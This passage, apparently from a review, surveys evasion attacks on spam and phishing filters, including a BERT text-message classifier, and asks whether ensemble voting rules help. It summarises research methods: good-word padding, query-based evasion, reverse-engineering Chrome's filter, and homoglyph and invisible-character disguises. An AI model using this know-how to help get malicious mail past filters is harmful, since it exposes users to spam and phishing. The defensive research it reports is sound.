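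They then counted the words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made matters worse for the spammer, since so many others were already padding their messages with them. The commonest English words did work, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best guesses were words that are much commoner in ordinary English than in a public collection of spam. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked did better still:

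| What the spammer can do | Words to pass naive Bayes | Words to pass maximum entropy | Test messages needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess only | 112 | 149 | 0 |
| Test, with a quick search | 59 | 20 | about 3,100 and 4,300 |
| Test, with a thorough search | 29 | 9 | about 62,000 and 69,000 |

About 150 words were enough without feedback, and about 30 with it. Whether the tests are worth sending depends on the scale of the spam operation. Lowd and Meek judged that 100,000 tests would be reasonable for a spammer with 10 million messages to deliver, but that 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts.

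Of the two filters, the one that missed less ordinary spam was easier to evade for an attacker who could send it test messages. It gave a few words very large negative weights, and an attacker who found those words needed only nine of them to get spam through. A developer who chooses an ensemble's strongest member by its miss rate on a fixed collection of examples may therefore choose the one that an adaptive attacker would defeat first.

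The lists of guessed words did not transfer well between filters. Words from Reuters news stories were the best list against naive Bayes (112 words needed on average) and the worst against maximum entropy (735). Words from online discussion groups were the best against maximum entropy (149) and the worst against naive Bayes (257). If a developer ran both filters under a flag-if-any rule, simple arithmetic on these averages suggests that a spammer could reach the target for both with roughly 190 words, about 50 from the first list and 140 from the second. That is about 28% more than the harder filter requires alone, but some or all of this gain would probably be lost. The combination would raise more false alarms than either filter, so the developer would have to make both less strict to get back to a false-alarm rate of 10%, and Lowd and Meek found filters with a rate of 5% easier to evade.

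In "Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters" (2005), Lowd and Meek doubted that most remedies would work. If a filter gave random wrong answers, the spammer would only have to send more test messages. A rule against lists of unrelated words would fail once the spammer worked the words into plausible sentences, which they suggested doing with a language model. Forcing the maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights raised the number of added words needed to evade it by 60–100%, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

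Frequent retraining was the only remedy that worked. Before retraining, the added words cut the amount of spam blocked by 63–87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on 5,000 messages that included spam disguised in the same way, the attacks had almost no effect. But nobody then searched for new words to use against the retrained filters, so this is closer to a static test than an adaptive one. Retraining also lets attackers corrupt a filter through its training messages. In experiments on the filter SpamBayes, Blaine Nelson found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make it unusable by teaching it to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

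Twenty years later, added words are still a problem for spam filters. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reviews tests of four kinds of disguise. Adding or substituting words severely reduced the filters' accuracy, while misspelling words and breaking them up had limited effects. The paper also cites work in which attacks with common words often succeeded only against particular filters, much as Lowd and Meek's lists did.

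### Learning a filter from its verdicts

A spammer can evade a filter by sending it test messages, without reconstructing it. Lowd and Meek (2005) proved this in *Adversarial Learning* for linear filters whose features are either present or absent, such as words. The spammer can always find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of test messages needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. This holds even though determining whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known efficient method always answers that question.

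The attacker must start with one message the filter blocks and one it lets through, and must know which features the filter uses. The proof also assumes that every change is equally undesirable to the attacker, but a spammer would rather remove an adjective than the product's name.

An ensemble that averages raw linear scores is itself a linear classifier, so the theorem applies to the whole ensemble. The attacker's guarantee holds even if the members and their weights are secret, because the method uses only the combined verdict. The same is true of SpamAssassin's total score, at least for a spammer who can switch each test on or off separately. The theorem does not cover a vote among linear filters that each return a yes or no.

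### The phishing filter in Google's browser

A phishing page imitates the site of a bank or another company to steal passwords. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which had over a billion users at the time. The filter ran on each user's own computer, so anyone who wanted to attack it already had a full copy.

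Google's phishing filter worked much like SpamAssassin. It added up the weights of 2,130 rules, converted the sum to a score between 0 and 1, and treated a page as suspicious from 0.5 upwards. The rules depended on 1,009 features, such as phrases on the page and parts of its web address. Google had disguised these features by hashing, which replaces each one with a code that nobody can reverse directly but anyone can use to check a guess. Liang and colleagues recovered 815 of the features with about a day of computing, which revealed 84.8% of the rules in full and another 9.2% in part.

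The researchers then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all 100 got past the version of Chrome current at the time. When they only added harmless elements to a page's structure, they needed 2.2 on average and never more than six. When they removed suspicious features instead, they needed at most five removals. Inserting six phrases into an imitation of a bank's login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784.

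A page that evaded Chrome's local filter also avoided the larger classifiers on Google's servers, because Chrome requested a further check only if the local filter found the page suspicious. This is a unanimous voting rule, since Chrome blocked a page only if both stages flagged it, and an attacker needed to evade only the weaker stage. Developers take the same risk when they use a screen that needs little compute to decide which texts to send to one that needs more.

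Google later added a neural network that classifies a page from an image of it. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) report in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* that they could also bypass this classifier completely, using pages that still looked convincing to a person.

### Proofpoint's visible scores

Proofpoint sells email filtering to organisations. Until at least September 2019, the product wrote its scores into each email's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. An attacker could collect many scored emails and train a copy of the classifier on them. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes how an attacker could study such a copy and write malicious emails that the real product would score favourably. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, researchers at Silent Break Security did this and got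 emails past the live system.

Neither account gives a success rate, so the case is evidence that the copying worked, but we can't tell from it how much detection fell. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, in its entry *CVE-2019-20634* (2020).

Voting offers no obvious protection against this kind of copying. If an ensemble reveals its combined score, an attacker can train a single model to copy the whole ensemble without knowing how many members it has. Hiding the score makes this harder, but Lowd and Meek's results show that verdicts alone can be enough.

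### Cheap attacks on phishing detectors

*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) argued that a typical phisher would not reverse-engineer a browser, because doing so takes skill and time and most phishing attempts fail anyway. The paper therefore concentrated on an attacker who has a rough idea of some features that detectors use but has no copy of the detector and can't test anything against it.

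They built 18 detectors from two collections of web pages, three types of classifier and three sets of features, and tried 12 attacks on them. They repeated everything 50 times with different random samples. Overall, the cheap attacks reduced detection by 3–10%, but the detectors that used all the features varied widely:

| Classifier | Share of phishing caught on the first collection, before and after the attack | Effect on the second collection |
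| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 86%, then 36% | Large fall |
| Random forest | about 95%, then about 80% | No significant change |
| Neural network | about 95%, then about 80% | Small but significant fall |

The random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that vote, held up much better than logistic regression, and on the second collection the attack had no measurable effect on it. This robustness can't be credited to voting, because the neural network did about as well without it and was slightly more robust on the first collection. The neural network also did much better than the forest on the second collection when Apruzzese and colleagues assumed a far more powerful attacker, who could alter the features inside the detector.

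Blind attacks sometimes backfired. A random forest that looked only at web addresses caught 56% of the original phishing pages in the first collection and about 84% of the disguised ones, because the attacker's guesses made the addresses look more suspicious. An attacker who could test the pages against the filter first would have noticed and tried something else.

### What real phishers do

Many laboratory attacks use gradients, which are calculated from a classifier's internal parameters and show which small change would lower its score fastest. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) brought academics and people from industry together in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* to ask whether criminals do the same. They presented three case studies from practice, one of which included 100 evasive phishing pages. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based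 Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a single real attacker who used gradients.

Phishers evade detectors by other means. Hyrum Anderson and Kevin Roundy, who co-wrote the paper, later gave a talk on evasive pages found in the wild. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* lists among its contents 11 tactics that phishers were using. In the related field of network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still found no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients. It cites an argument that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the detector or queries to it.

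This is only partly good news for a developer. Investigators can study only the attacks they find, and the most successful ones are the hardest to find. Criminals also have no reason to calculate an attack while simple tricks work, so the absence of sophisticated attacks may reflect how little effort it takes to evade the filters. Still, that absence suggests that in everyday phishing, resistance to low-effort attacks by people who don't know how the filter works matters more than resistance to an attacker with full access to it.

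A 2021 contest suggests what a more determined attacker can do. The organisers gave contestants 10 phishing pages and seven detectors, and awarded a point each time an altered page looked the same but scored below 0.1 on a detector. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, internal testing had shown that all 70 points could be won after "a few days of intense effort". That is a lot of work for one phishing page, but it would be reasonable if the same method worked on thousands.

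### Phishing detectors in 2025 and 2026

Newer phishing detectors look at more than words and addresses. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 some security companies had begun to use classifiers that check whether a page looks like a well-known brand's. Other detectors examine parts of a page, such as the logo or the area that asks for a password. Jeon, Son and colleagues (2025) tested recent detectors of this kind against evasion because, they wrote, the detectors' robustness was still not well understood. *Adversarial Attacks on Phishing Webpage Detectors via Heuristic Search Techniques* (Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo, 2026) presents new ways to get past phishing detectors.

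Some developers are also moving detection back onto the user's computer. In *PhishLang*, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) present a browser extension that runs a small language model over a page's source code. The extension is fast and protects users' privacy, but it gives attackers a complete copy of the detector, as Chrome's filter did.

The project's earlier paper, *PhishLang* (2024), describes tests with 16 kinds of page change taken from Montaruli and colleagues. The simulated attacker saw the detector's confidence score after each change and used it to choose the next. The developers then patched the detector and repeated the tests. Like Lowd and Meek's retraining, the patches address changes the developers already knew about, and an attacker with a copy of the extension can look for others.

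## Spam-filter ensembles tested under attack, 2008 to 2015

In the 2000s several researchers suggested that an ensemble should be harder to evade than a single classifier, because the attacker has to fool more than one member. Perdisci and colleagues argued in 2006 that evading several models of normal network traffic was intuitively harder than evading one. Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera, Fabio Roli and others at the University of Cagliari in Italy seem to have been the first to test the idea at length, mostly on spam. In *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments* (2010), Biggio, Fumera and Roli wrote that nobody had investigated the claim in depth and that it "remains questionable".

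### One fake fingerprint

A counterexample came from biometrics. Suppose a door lock compares a visitor's face and fingerprint with stored records, averages the two match scores and opens if the average is above 0.6. An impostor who fakes only the fingerprint might score 0.3 on the face and 1 on the fingerprint. The average is 0.65, so the door opens.

Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju studied multimodal biometric systems in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (2009), which Biggio and colleagues cite as evidence that faking one trait can be enough to defeat such a system. In *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* (2010), Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju gave two general reasons to doubt that combined systems are safer. These systems have more points an intruder can attack, and the intruder may need to defeat only some of the parts, as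 with a weighted vote.

The biometric evidence against combined systems is weaker than it first appeared. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues pointed out in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems* (2011) that the early results assumed the fake was a perfect copy of the real trait. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) simulated fakes of varying quality and found that combined systems were generally, but not always, more robust than single ones.

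Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju also proposed two new ways to combine the scores that account for how secure each trait is as well as how well it matches. Both resisted fakes better than the usual rules. A developer who sets a screen's weights only by each member's accuracy leaves out how secure each member is.

### Spreading the weight

In 2010 the Cagliari group tested a different reason for using ensembles. Averaging may spread a linear filter's points more evenly across words, which would force a spammer to change more of them. The idea came from Kolcz and Teo's *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (2009). Training gives the most points to the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail, and spammers can often guess which words these are. Reducing the filter's dependence on them may make it somewhat less accurate on ordinary spam.

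They measured how evenly a filter spreads its points. Sort the n weights by size, ignoring plus and minus signs, and let F(k) be the share of the total that the k largest hold. Biggio and colleagues condensed this into a single number:

E = 2 / (n − 1) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

E is 1 if all the weights are the same size and 0 if one word holds all the weight. The toy filter with "pills" and "meeting" had weights of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The running shares of the total weight are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, which add up to 3.7, so E is 2/4 × (5 − 3.7), or 0.65.

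One of Kolcz and Teo's methods for spreading the points is to train several linear filters, each with a random selection of words left out, and average the results. A filter trained without "pills" has to identify the same advertisements by "free" and other weaker words, so those words get more points. In the average, "pills" counts for less than it would in a filter trained on every word.

### Bagging and random feature subsets

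Biggio and colleagues noticed that this method was nearly the same as the random subspace method, an established way to build ensembles. For each member, the developer picks a new random subset of the features, say half the words, and trains the member on all the emails using only those words. The developer then averages the members' scores.

Biggio and colleagues wondered whether bagging would spread the points across more words as well. To bag a filter with 20,000 training emails, the developer draws 20,000 emails at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some emails come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all. The developer trains one member on this sample, draws a new sample for the next member, and again averages the scores. Every member uses all the words but trains on a different mix of emails, so a word that dominates the full collection may matter less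 in some samples. The researchers found this intuition hard to derive mathematically, so they tested it.

### The 2010 experiment

The researchers used the TREC 2007 collection, which contains 75,419 emails that one mail server received between April and July 2007. About two thirds are spam. They trained filters on the first 20,000 emails, using 20,000 words as features, and tested them on the next 20,000 emails. The filters were either logistic regression models or support vector machines, which place the boundary between spam and legitimate mail as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The ensembles had 5, 10 or 20 members, and the researchers varied how many words or emails they gave each member.

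They then simulated a spammer who could change up to a certain number of words in every spam message, by adding words with negative points or disguising words with positive ones. They gave the spammer three levels of knowledge:

- With full knowledge, the spammer knew every weight and changed the most useful words first. This is the worst case for the filter.
- With partial knowledge, the spammer worked from the correct ranking of words after the researchers had swapped randomly chosen pairs in it.
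- With no knowledge of the weights, the spammer went through the filter's words in random order.

The researchers scored each filter by the share of spam it caught, averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%. An ensemble therefore couldn't do better just by flagging more mail. Without an attack, the single filters and the most even version of each ensemble did as follows:

| Filter | Spam caught | Evenness (E) |
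| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, single | 99.4% | 0.309 |
| Logistic regression, random subsets | 99.6% | 0.342 |
| Logistic regression, bagging | 99.7% | 0.346 |
| Support vector machine, single | 99.3% | 0.233 |
| Support vector machine, random subsets | 99.2% | 0.251 |
| Support vector machine, bagging | 99.7% | 0.274 |

The weights became slightly more even, and accuracy hardly changed. Small ensembles, however, could make the weights less even. An ensemble of five logistic regression members that each used 30% of the words had an evenness of 0.258, lower than the single filter's.

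Bagging made both kinds of filter more robust to the worst-case attack at every setting. Random subsets helped logistic regression a little with 10 or 20 members but not with 5, and they never helped the support vector machine, though its weights sometimes became more even. So more even weights usually went with robustness but didn't guarantee it. No filter caught any spam once the spammer had changed enough words.

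How much the spammer knew mattered far more than whether the filter was an ensemble. A spammer with full knowledge had to change fewer than 20 words to reduce the share of spam caught by the logistic regression filters, single or combined, to 80%. A spammer with partial knowledge had to change more than 60 words, and one with no knowledge had to change more than 400. For these two weaker attacks, the researchers reported results for ensembles of 10 members. Bagging and random subsets both made logistic regression slightly more robust. Bagging also helped the support vector machine against both attacks, but random subsets helped it only against the spammer with no knowledge.

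The experiment supports Kolcz and Teo's idea, but it is weak evidence for voting. An average of linear scores is itself a single linear filter, so Biggio and colleagues were comparing ways to set one filter's weights, and the spammer never had to fool several members separately. A developer may also be able to get the same benefit without an ensemble. The later paper *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* states that a suitable regulariser (a training penalty that favours some patterns of weights over others) can drastically improve the security of a single linear classifier.

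### Setting SpamAssassin's points

Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment on SpamAssassin, using the same methods to decide how many points each of its tests should add. They left out the tests that never matched an email in the collection, which was about half of them, and kept 549. Nine of these report the result of SpamAssassin's built-in word filter, and they separate spam from legitimate mail much better than the rest do. For comparison, the researchers also tried the points that SpamAssassin's developers had adjusted by hand:

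| How the points were set | Spam caught, no attack | Evenness (E) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the developers | 97.4% | 0.601 |
| Logistic regression, single | 98.4% | 0.200 |
| Support vector machine, single | 98.3% | 0.147 |
| Support vector machine, bagging (most even) | 98.5% | 0.162 |
| Support vector machine, random subsets (most even) | 96.8% | 0.434 |

This time random subsets nearly always made the filter more robust to the worst-case attack, while bagging made little difference. This is probably because random subsets of the tests often include few or none of the nine strong ones, so members trained on them must assign points to other tests, whereas bagged members are trained on all nine and rely on them as heavily as a single filter would.

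The developers' points caught slightly less ordinary spam than the single filters but were much more robust to the worst-case attack. Ensembles built from random subsets were as robust as the developers' points, and sometimes more so, when the spammer could change many tests. When the spammer had only partial knowledge, the two single filters held up about as well as the developers' points, and against random changes they held up better. Evenly spread weights are therefore mainly a defence against someone who knows which tests matter most.

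Applying this to a vote among complete classifiers is a problem because the simulated spammer could switch off any test in one step, whether it looked for a greeting or reported the verdict of the whole word filter. In practice, getting past a word filter can take dozens of added words. If the strongest member is also the hardest to fool, moving weight away from it can make the vote easier to evade, as happened with the weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in the earlier example. Spreading the weight is safer when the members are about equally hard to fool.

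### Adding more tests

Developers of spam filters often respond to a new trick by adding a test for it. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, asked whether this makes the whole filter harder to evade. They started SpamAssassin with 119 tests and added 100 at a time until it had 619, without changing the points assigned to existing tests or the threshold of 5.

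They based their model of the spammer on the game by Dalvi and colleagues. The spammer gained 1 unit, or 5 in a second run, for each message that got through, and lost 1 unit for each point removed from a message's score. Disguising a spam message that scored 8 would lose the spammer about 3 units, so the spammer would do it for a gain of 5 but not for a gain of 1. If a new batch of tests raised the message's score to 11, the loss would be about 6 units, and the spammer would give up even for a gain of 5.

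The filter did better as the number of tests grew, even when the spammer knew all of them and adapted. When the spammer kept the disguise that had beaten the previous version, the new tests caught most of the messages again. With the larger sets of tests, the old disguise left the spammer worse off than sending the spam unchanged, presumably because disguising it still took some effort.

This is direct evidence about a weighted vote, because each SpamAssassin test is a member of the ensemble. But the model measures the effort needed to evade the filter as the message's score minus the threshold, so lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 would also make every message harder to disguise. New tests can also add points to legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues allowed for this by counting a false alarm as ten times as bad as a missed spam message, but they reported only a combined score for each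 step, with no separate false-alarm rate. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would remain at a fixed false-alarm rate. In their 2010 paper, they called the game's assumptions unrealistic and wrote that the game had not led to clear-cut conclusions.

### Flag-if-any against a single filter

The 2009 chapter also compared a single linear filter that used all of SpamAssassin's tests with ensembles that divided the tests among their members. One member of each ensemble was the built-in word filter, and two or ten linear filters shared the remaining tests. An ensemble flagged a message if any member did.

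Without an attack, the single filter missed less spam and raised fewer false alarms than the ensembles. With a false alarm counted as 100 times as bad as a miss, the ensembles' errors in these conditions were two to three times as bad as the single filter's. But when the spammer could switch off one test in each message, the single filter missed about 70% of spam and the ensembles missed 35–45%. On average, the spammer had to make up to twice as many changes to get past an ensemble as to get past the single filter.

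The two designs had different false-alarm rates, which gave the ensembles an unfair advantage under attack. The group also studied the comparison mathematically in *Multiple classifier systems for adversarial classification tasks* (2009). Their model has 300 independent tests worth one point each. Each test matches 25% of spam and 15% of legitimate mail, so an average spam message matches 75 tests and an average legitimate one matches 45. The paper reports that dividing the tests among two to five members, and flagging a message if any member flags it, makes the filter less accurate without an attack but harder to evade. Both effects grow with the number of members.

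At equal false-alarm rates, however, the single filter seems to be harder to evade in the model. It flags about 1% of legitimate mail at a threshold of 61 matches. The average spam message has 75, so the spammer has to remove 15. If two members have 150 tests each, either can raise a false alarm on its own, so both need a stricter threshold, about 35 matches each. An average spam message matches only 37 or 38 of each member's tests, so removing about nine matches in all is enough on average.

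Extra false alarms probably explain part of why the ensembles of real SpamAssassin tests did so much better. Another reason may be that the single filter depended heavily on a few strong tests, so losing one of them was disastrous. In the mathematical model every test is worth the same, so the single filter doesn't have this weakness.

### Keeping the weights secret

If an attacker's knowledge matters so much, a developer might try to limit it. In their 2008 paper *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed preparing many sets of weights and choosing one at random.

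Suppose a filter is equally likely to be using either of two sets of weights. A disguise that costs the spammer 3 units gets past the first set only, and one that costs 6 gets past both. A message that gets through earns the spammer 5. If the spammer knows the filter is using the first set, the 3-unit disguise makes a profit of 2. If the spammer doesn't know which set is in use, that disguise works half the time, for an expected gain of 2.5 at a cost of 3. The 6-unit disguise always loses money. A spammer who doesn't know the weights therefore does best to send the message undisguised, and the filter catches it.

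The researchers prepared 100 sets of weights for SpamAssassin's 619 tests by training a support vector machine on 100 different random samples of 1,000 emails. They then tested the filter on 55,419 other emails. The spammer always knew all 100 sets:

| What the spammer does | Spam missed |
| --- | --- |
| Sends spam undisguised | 0.97% |
| Disguises it, knowing which set is in use | 19.55% |
| Disguises it, not knowing which set is in use | 11.21% |

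The false-alarm rate was 0.69% in all three cases, so the comparison is fair. Hiding the choice prevented a little under half of the extra misses the attack caused.

But the experiment supports secrecy more than voting. It did not compare the ensemble with any single member, and a developer could keep the weights of a single classifier secret in the same way. The spammer also had to choose a disguise without sending test messages. A spammer who could send them might work out which set the filter was using if it kept the same one for long.

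Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, took the idea further. They first showed that random training alone doesn't spread an ensemble's reliance across features very well. In a random forest of 100 decision trees trained on spam data with 57 features, nine of the features appeared in at least 80% of the trees. Yang and Chen made the trees less likely to use the most vulnerable features and used a random selection of trees for each new message. In their tests on spam and network intrusions, these changes made the forest more robust.

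In their introductory example, however, some of the gain comes from a change in the voting rule. A spammer has to change two features to get past a majority of three trees, but three features when the filter picks two trees and lets a message through only if both pass it. This flag-if-any rule may raise more false alarms. The Cagliari group returned to random choice in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Biggio, Pillai and Roli, 2017), this time treating it as a game between the classifier and the attacker.

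### One-and-a-half-class ensembles

An ordinary spam filter learns a boundary between spam and legitimate mail. A strange message that resembles neither may fall on the legitimate side because the training data contained nothing like it. A one-class classifier learns from a single kind of example, such as legitimate mail, and can flag whatever looks different. It is harder to fool with strange messages but usually less accurate on ordinary ones.

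Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, combined the two approaches. Their ensemble has three members: an ordinary two-class filter, a one-class classifier trained on legitimate mail and another trained on spam. A fourth classifier, also one-class and trained on the three scores that legitimate mail receives, makes the final decision by flagging messages with an unusual combination of scores.

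They tested it on 5,000 of the TREC emails, using 500 words as features and keeping false alarms below 1%. They attacked each classifier separately, including the full ensemble. One simulated attacker knew the classifier completely and used gradients to find the best changes to an email. Another had only 500 emails, labelled with the classifier's verdicts, and used them to train a copy on which to practise the attack.

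Without an attack, the ensemble caught about as much spam as the two-class filter, while both one-class members caught very little. As either attacker changed more words, the two-class filter's detection fell sharply and the ensemble's fell more slowly. The researchers found a similar pattern with 2,000 PDF files, some containing malware. Here the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove them. The ensemble was slightly less accurate than the two-class classifier on unaltered files, but clearly better than all three members under attack.

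This experiment comes closest of the Cagliari experiments to the comparison that matters here, because the attacker adapted to both the ensemble and each member, and the false-alarm limits were equal. Its weakness is that the final classifier's score changes very little for messages far from any legitimate example, so an attacker who follows gradients may get stuck where another kind of search would succeed. The researchers suggested starting the search from several points, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

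The one-and-a-half-class ensemble also wasn't a weighted vote. It can flag a message because one of its scores is unusually low, so an attacker who lowers one member's score too far may be caught. In a weighted vote, lowering any member's score always brings the attacker closer to getting through.

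## Voting rules compared on disguised text-message spam, 2026

The Cagliari group studied averaged scores and flag-if-any rules in separate experiments, mostly with linear filters. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tried the flag-if-any, majority and unanimous rules on the same disguised text messages. Their ensembles combined models ranging from simple word filters to a small language model.

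### Seven models and nine disguises

The collection contains 67,010 messages from 2012 to 2024, about 39% of them spam. Salman and colleagues kept 5,000 harmless messages and 5,000 spam messages for testing and trained seven models on the rest. They then picked 300 of the test spam messages at random and disguised them. (The real number may be 392, because a result such as 94.1% is impossible with 300 messages but fits 369 out of 392.)

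The researchers used nine kinds of disguise. A careful reader would notice six of them: altered spacing, three kinds of one-letter typing error, symbols in place of letters, and substitute words. The other three change the underlying character codes by adding invisible characters, using look-alike letters from other alphabets, or reordering the characters. To check whether these three survive delivery, the researchers sent ten messages of each kind to an Android phone and an iPhone. The reordered text didn't arrive intact, so only the other eight disguises are useful to a spammer.

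The disguises also work on commercial products. Mezo, a spam filter for Android phones, caught 89.6% of the messages before they were disguised and 41.2% after letters were replaced with look-alikes.

Of the seven models, BERT is a language model that had learned from general text before the researchers trained it on spam. fastText is a fast classifier that uses parts of words. The LSTM and the CNN are neural networks that process a message as a sequence of words. The support vector machine, the random forest and LightGBM (another ensemble of decision trees) classify a message only by which words it contains.

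| Model | False-alarm rate | Ordinary spam caught | Caught with altered spacing | Caught with look-alike letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.30% | 98.9% | 94.1% | 41.3% |
| fastText | 0.34% | 97.3% | 76.3% | 33.4% |
| LSTM | 2.90% | 94.4% | 49.7% | 72.4% |
| CNN | 1.82% | 92.2% | 35.9% | 32.1% |
| Support vector machine | 0.28% | 90.5% | 12.5% | 13.3% |
| Random forest | 0.32% | 86.5% | 12.8% | 7.1% |
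| LightGBM | 0.42% | 85.3% | 9.9% | 6.6% |

All seven members catch at least 85% of ordinary spam, but their catch rates differ more on disguised spam, so the results on ordinary spam alone are not enough to judge whether they are fit to vote together. BERT catches the most spam of every kind except messages disguised with look-alike letters, where the LSTM catches far more.

### Detection under each rule

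With all seven models voting, the three rules gave very different results:

| Disguise | Best single model | Flag-if-any | Majority vote | Unanimous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.0% (BERT) | 99.7% | 89.0% | 51.0% |
| Altered spacing | 94.1% (BERT) | 96.9% | 32.9% | 3.8% |
| Inserted letters | 96.9% (BERT) | 98.2% | 35.0% | 4.6% |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% (BERT) | 97.7% | 34.2% | 5.4% |
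| Swapped letters | 95.9% (BERT) | 98.7% | 37.2% | 5.6% |
| Symbols for letters | 96.4% (BERT) | 98.0% | 35.2% | 4.9% |
| Substitute words | 97.2% (BERT) | 98.5% | 35.2% | 5.4% |
| Invisible characters | 94.9% (BERT) | 96.2% | 20.2% | 2.8% |
| Look-alike letters | 72.4% (LSTM) | 85.0% | 17.6% | 2.0% |

By definition, the flag-if-any rule catches at least as much spam as the best single model. It caught between 1 and 3 percentage points more for most disguises and nearly 13 more for look-alike letters. The majority vote caught about 60 points less than BERT on every visible disguise.

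### How weak members sink the majority

Under majority voting, at least four of the seven models must flag a message. BERT, fastText and the LSTM can supply only three votes, so at least one of the four weakest models must also flag it. The best of those four catches 35.9% of the spam with altered spacing.

In a smaller ensemble, BERT, fastText and the LSTM unanimously flagged 43.4% of the messages with altered spacing, while a majority vote of all seven models flagged only 32.9%. So on at least 10.5% of the messages, the three best models all voted "spam" and the other four outvoted them.

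The weak models also tend to fail together. The support vector machine, the random forest and LightGBM all work from the same list of whole words, and changing one letter turns a familiar spam word into one that is not on the list. A single disguise can therefore make all three vote wrongly. BERT breaks an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces and may still recognise some of them. Salman and colleagues cite earlier research showing that how a model divides text affects the transfer of attacks more than its architecture does. They recommend mixing models that divide text differently, although three of their own seven use the same word list.

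Dropping the four weakest models helps a good deal. A majority vote of BERT, fastText and the LSTM caught 80.1% of the messages with altered spacing and 45.4% of those with look-alike letters. But BERT alone did better on altered spacing, and the LSTM alone did better on look-alike letters.

Salman and colleagues didn't test a weighted vote, but we can roughly estimate how one would do by applying Kuncheva and Rodríguez's formula, which sets each weight by the log odds that a member is right, to the models' accuracy on ordinary messages. BERT gets a weight of 0.21, fastText 0.18, the LSTM 0.13 and each of the others between 0.11 and 0.13. Together, BERT, fastText and the LSTM hold just over half the weight, so a message is flagged if all three flag it, whatever the other models' results. On spam with altered spacing, the vote would catch at least the 43.4% that all three flag, but the published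 figures don't show how much more.

BERT catches 94.1% of these messages, but its weight would still be far too small to decide a case alone. The weights are nearly equal because the models' accuracy on ordinary messages ranges only from 92.6% to 99.3%. A developer would need results on disguised spam, including spam with look-alike letters, to know when BERT deserves much more weight.

Voting has also given disappointing results in network intrusion detection. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports that attacks transferred from other models succeeded 60% of the time against a majority vote and 55% against averaged scores. A model trained to combine the members' outputs did only slightly better, with attacks succeeding 52% of the time.

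### The price in false alarms

Flag-if-any caught the most disguised spam, but it also flagged far more harmless messages than BERT did:

| Filter | False-alarm rate | Caught with altered spacing | Caught with look-alike letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT alone | 0.30% | 94.1% | 41.3% |
| LSTM alone | 2.90% | 49.7% | 72.4% |
| Three best models, flag-if-any | 2.86% | 96.7% | 83.4% |
| All seven models, flag-if-any | 11.36% | 96.9% | 85.0% |

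Going from three models to seven roughly quadruples the false alarms and catches hardly any more spam. Going from BERT alone to three models is harder to judge, because false alarms rise almost tenfold and rules are comparable only at equal false-alarm rates. Salman and colleagues didn't test BERT with a threshold low enough to flag 2.86% of harmless messages, as the three-model ensemble does. A lower threshold might well make up the 2.6 points by which BERT trails on altered spacing, but it seems much less likely to add the 42 points needed to match the ensemble on look-alike letters.

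The LSTM is a fairer comparison because its false-alarm rate is about the same as the three-model ensemble's. On messages disguised with look-alike letters, the ensemble caught 11 percentage points more than the LSTM. This is reasonable evidence that flag-if-any can beat the best member on a fixed set of disguised messages, unless BERT with a lower threshold would have done better than both.

The false-alarm figures are not entirely consistent. An ensemble under flag-if-any must raise at least as many false alarms as the member with the most, but the three-model figure of 2.86% is slightly below the LSTM's 2.90%. The ensemble's rate also can't exceed the sum of its members' rates, which is 6.38% for the seven models, but the reported figure is 11.36%. If the separate rates are right, the seven-model ensemble flags between 2.90% and 6.38% of harmless messages, which is at least nine times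 BERT's rate.

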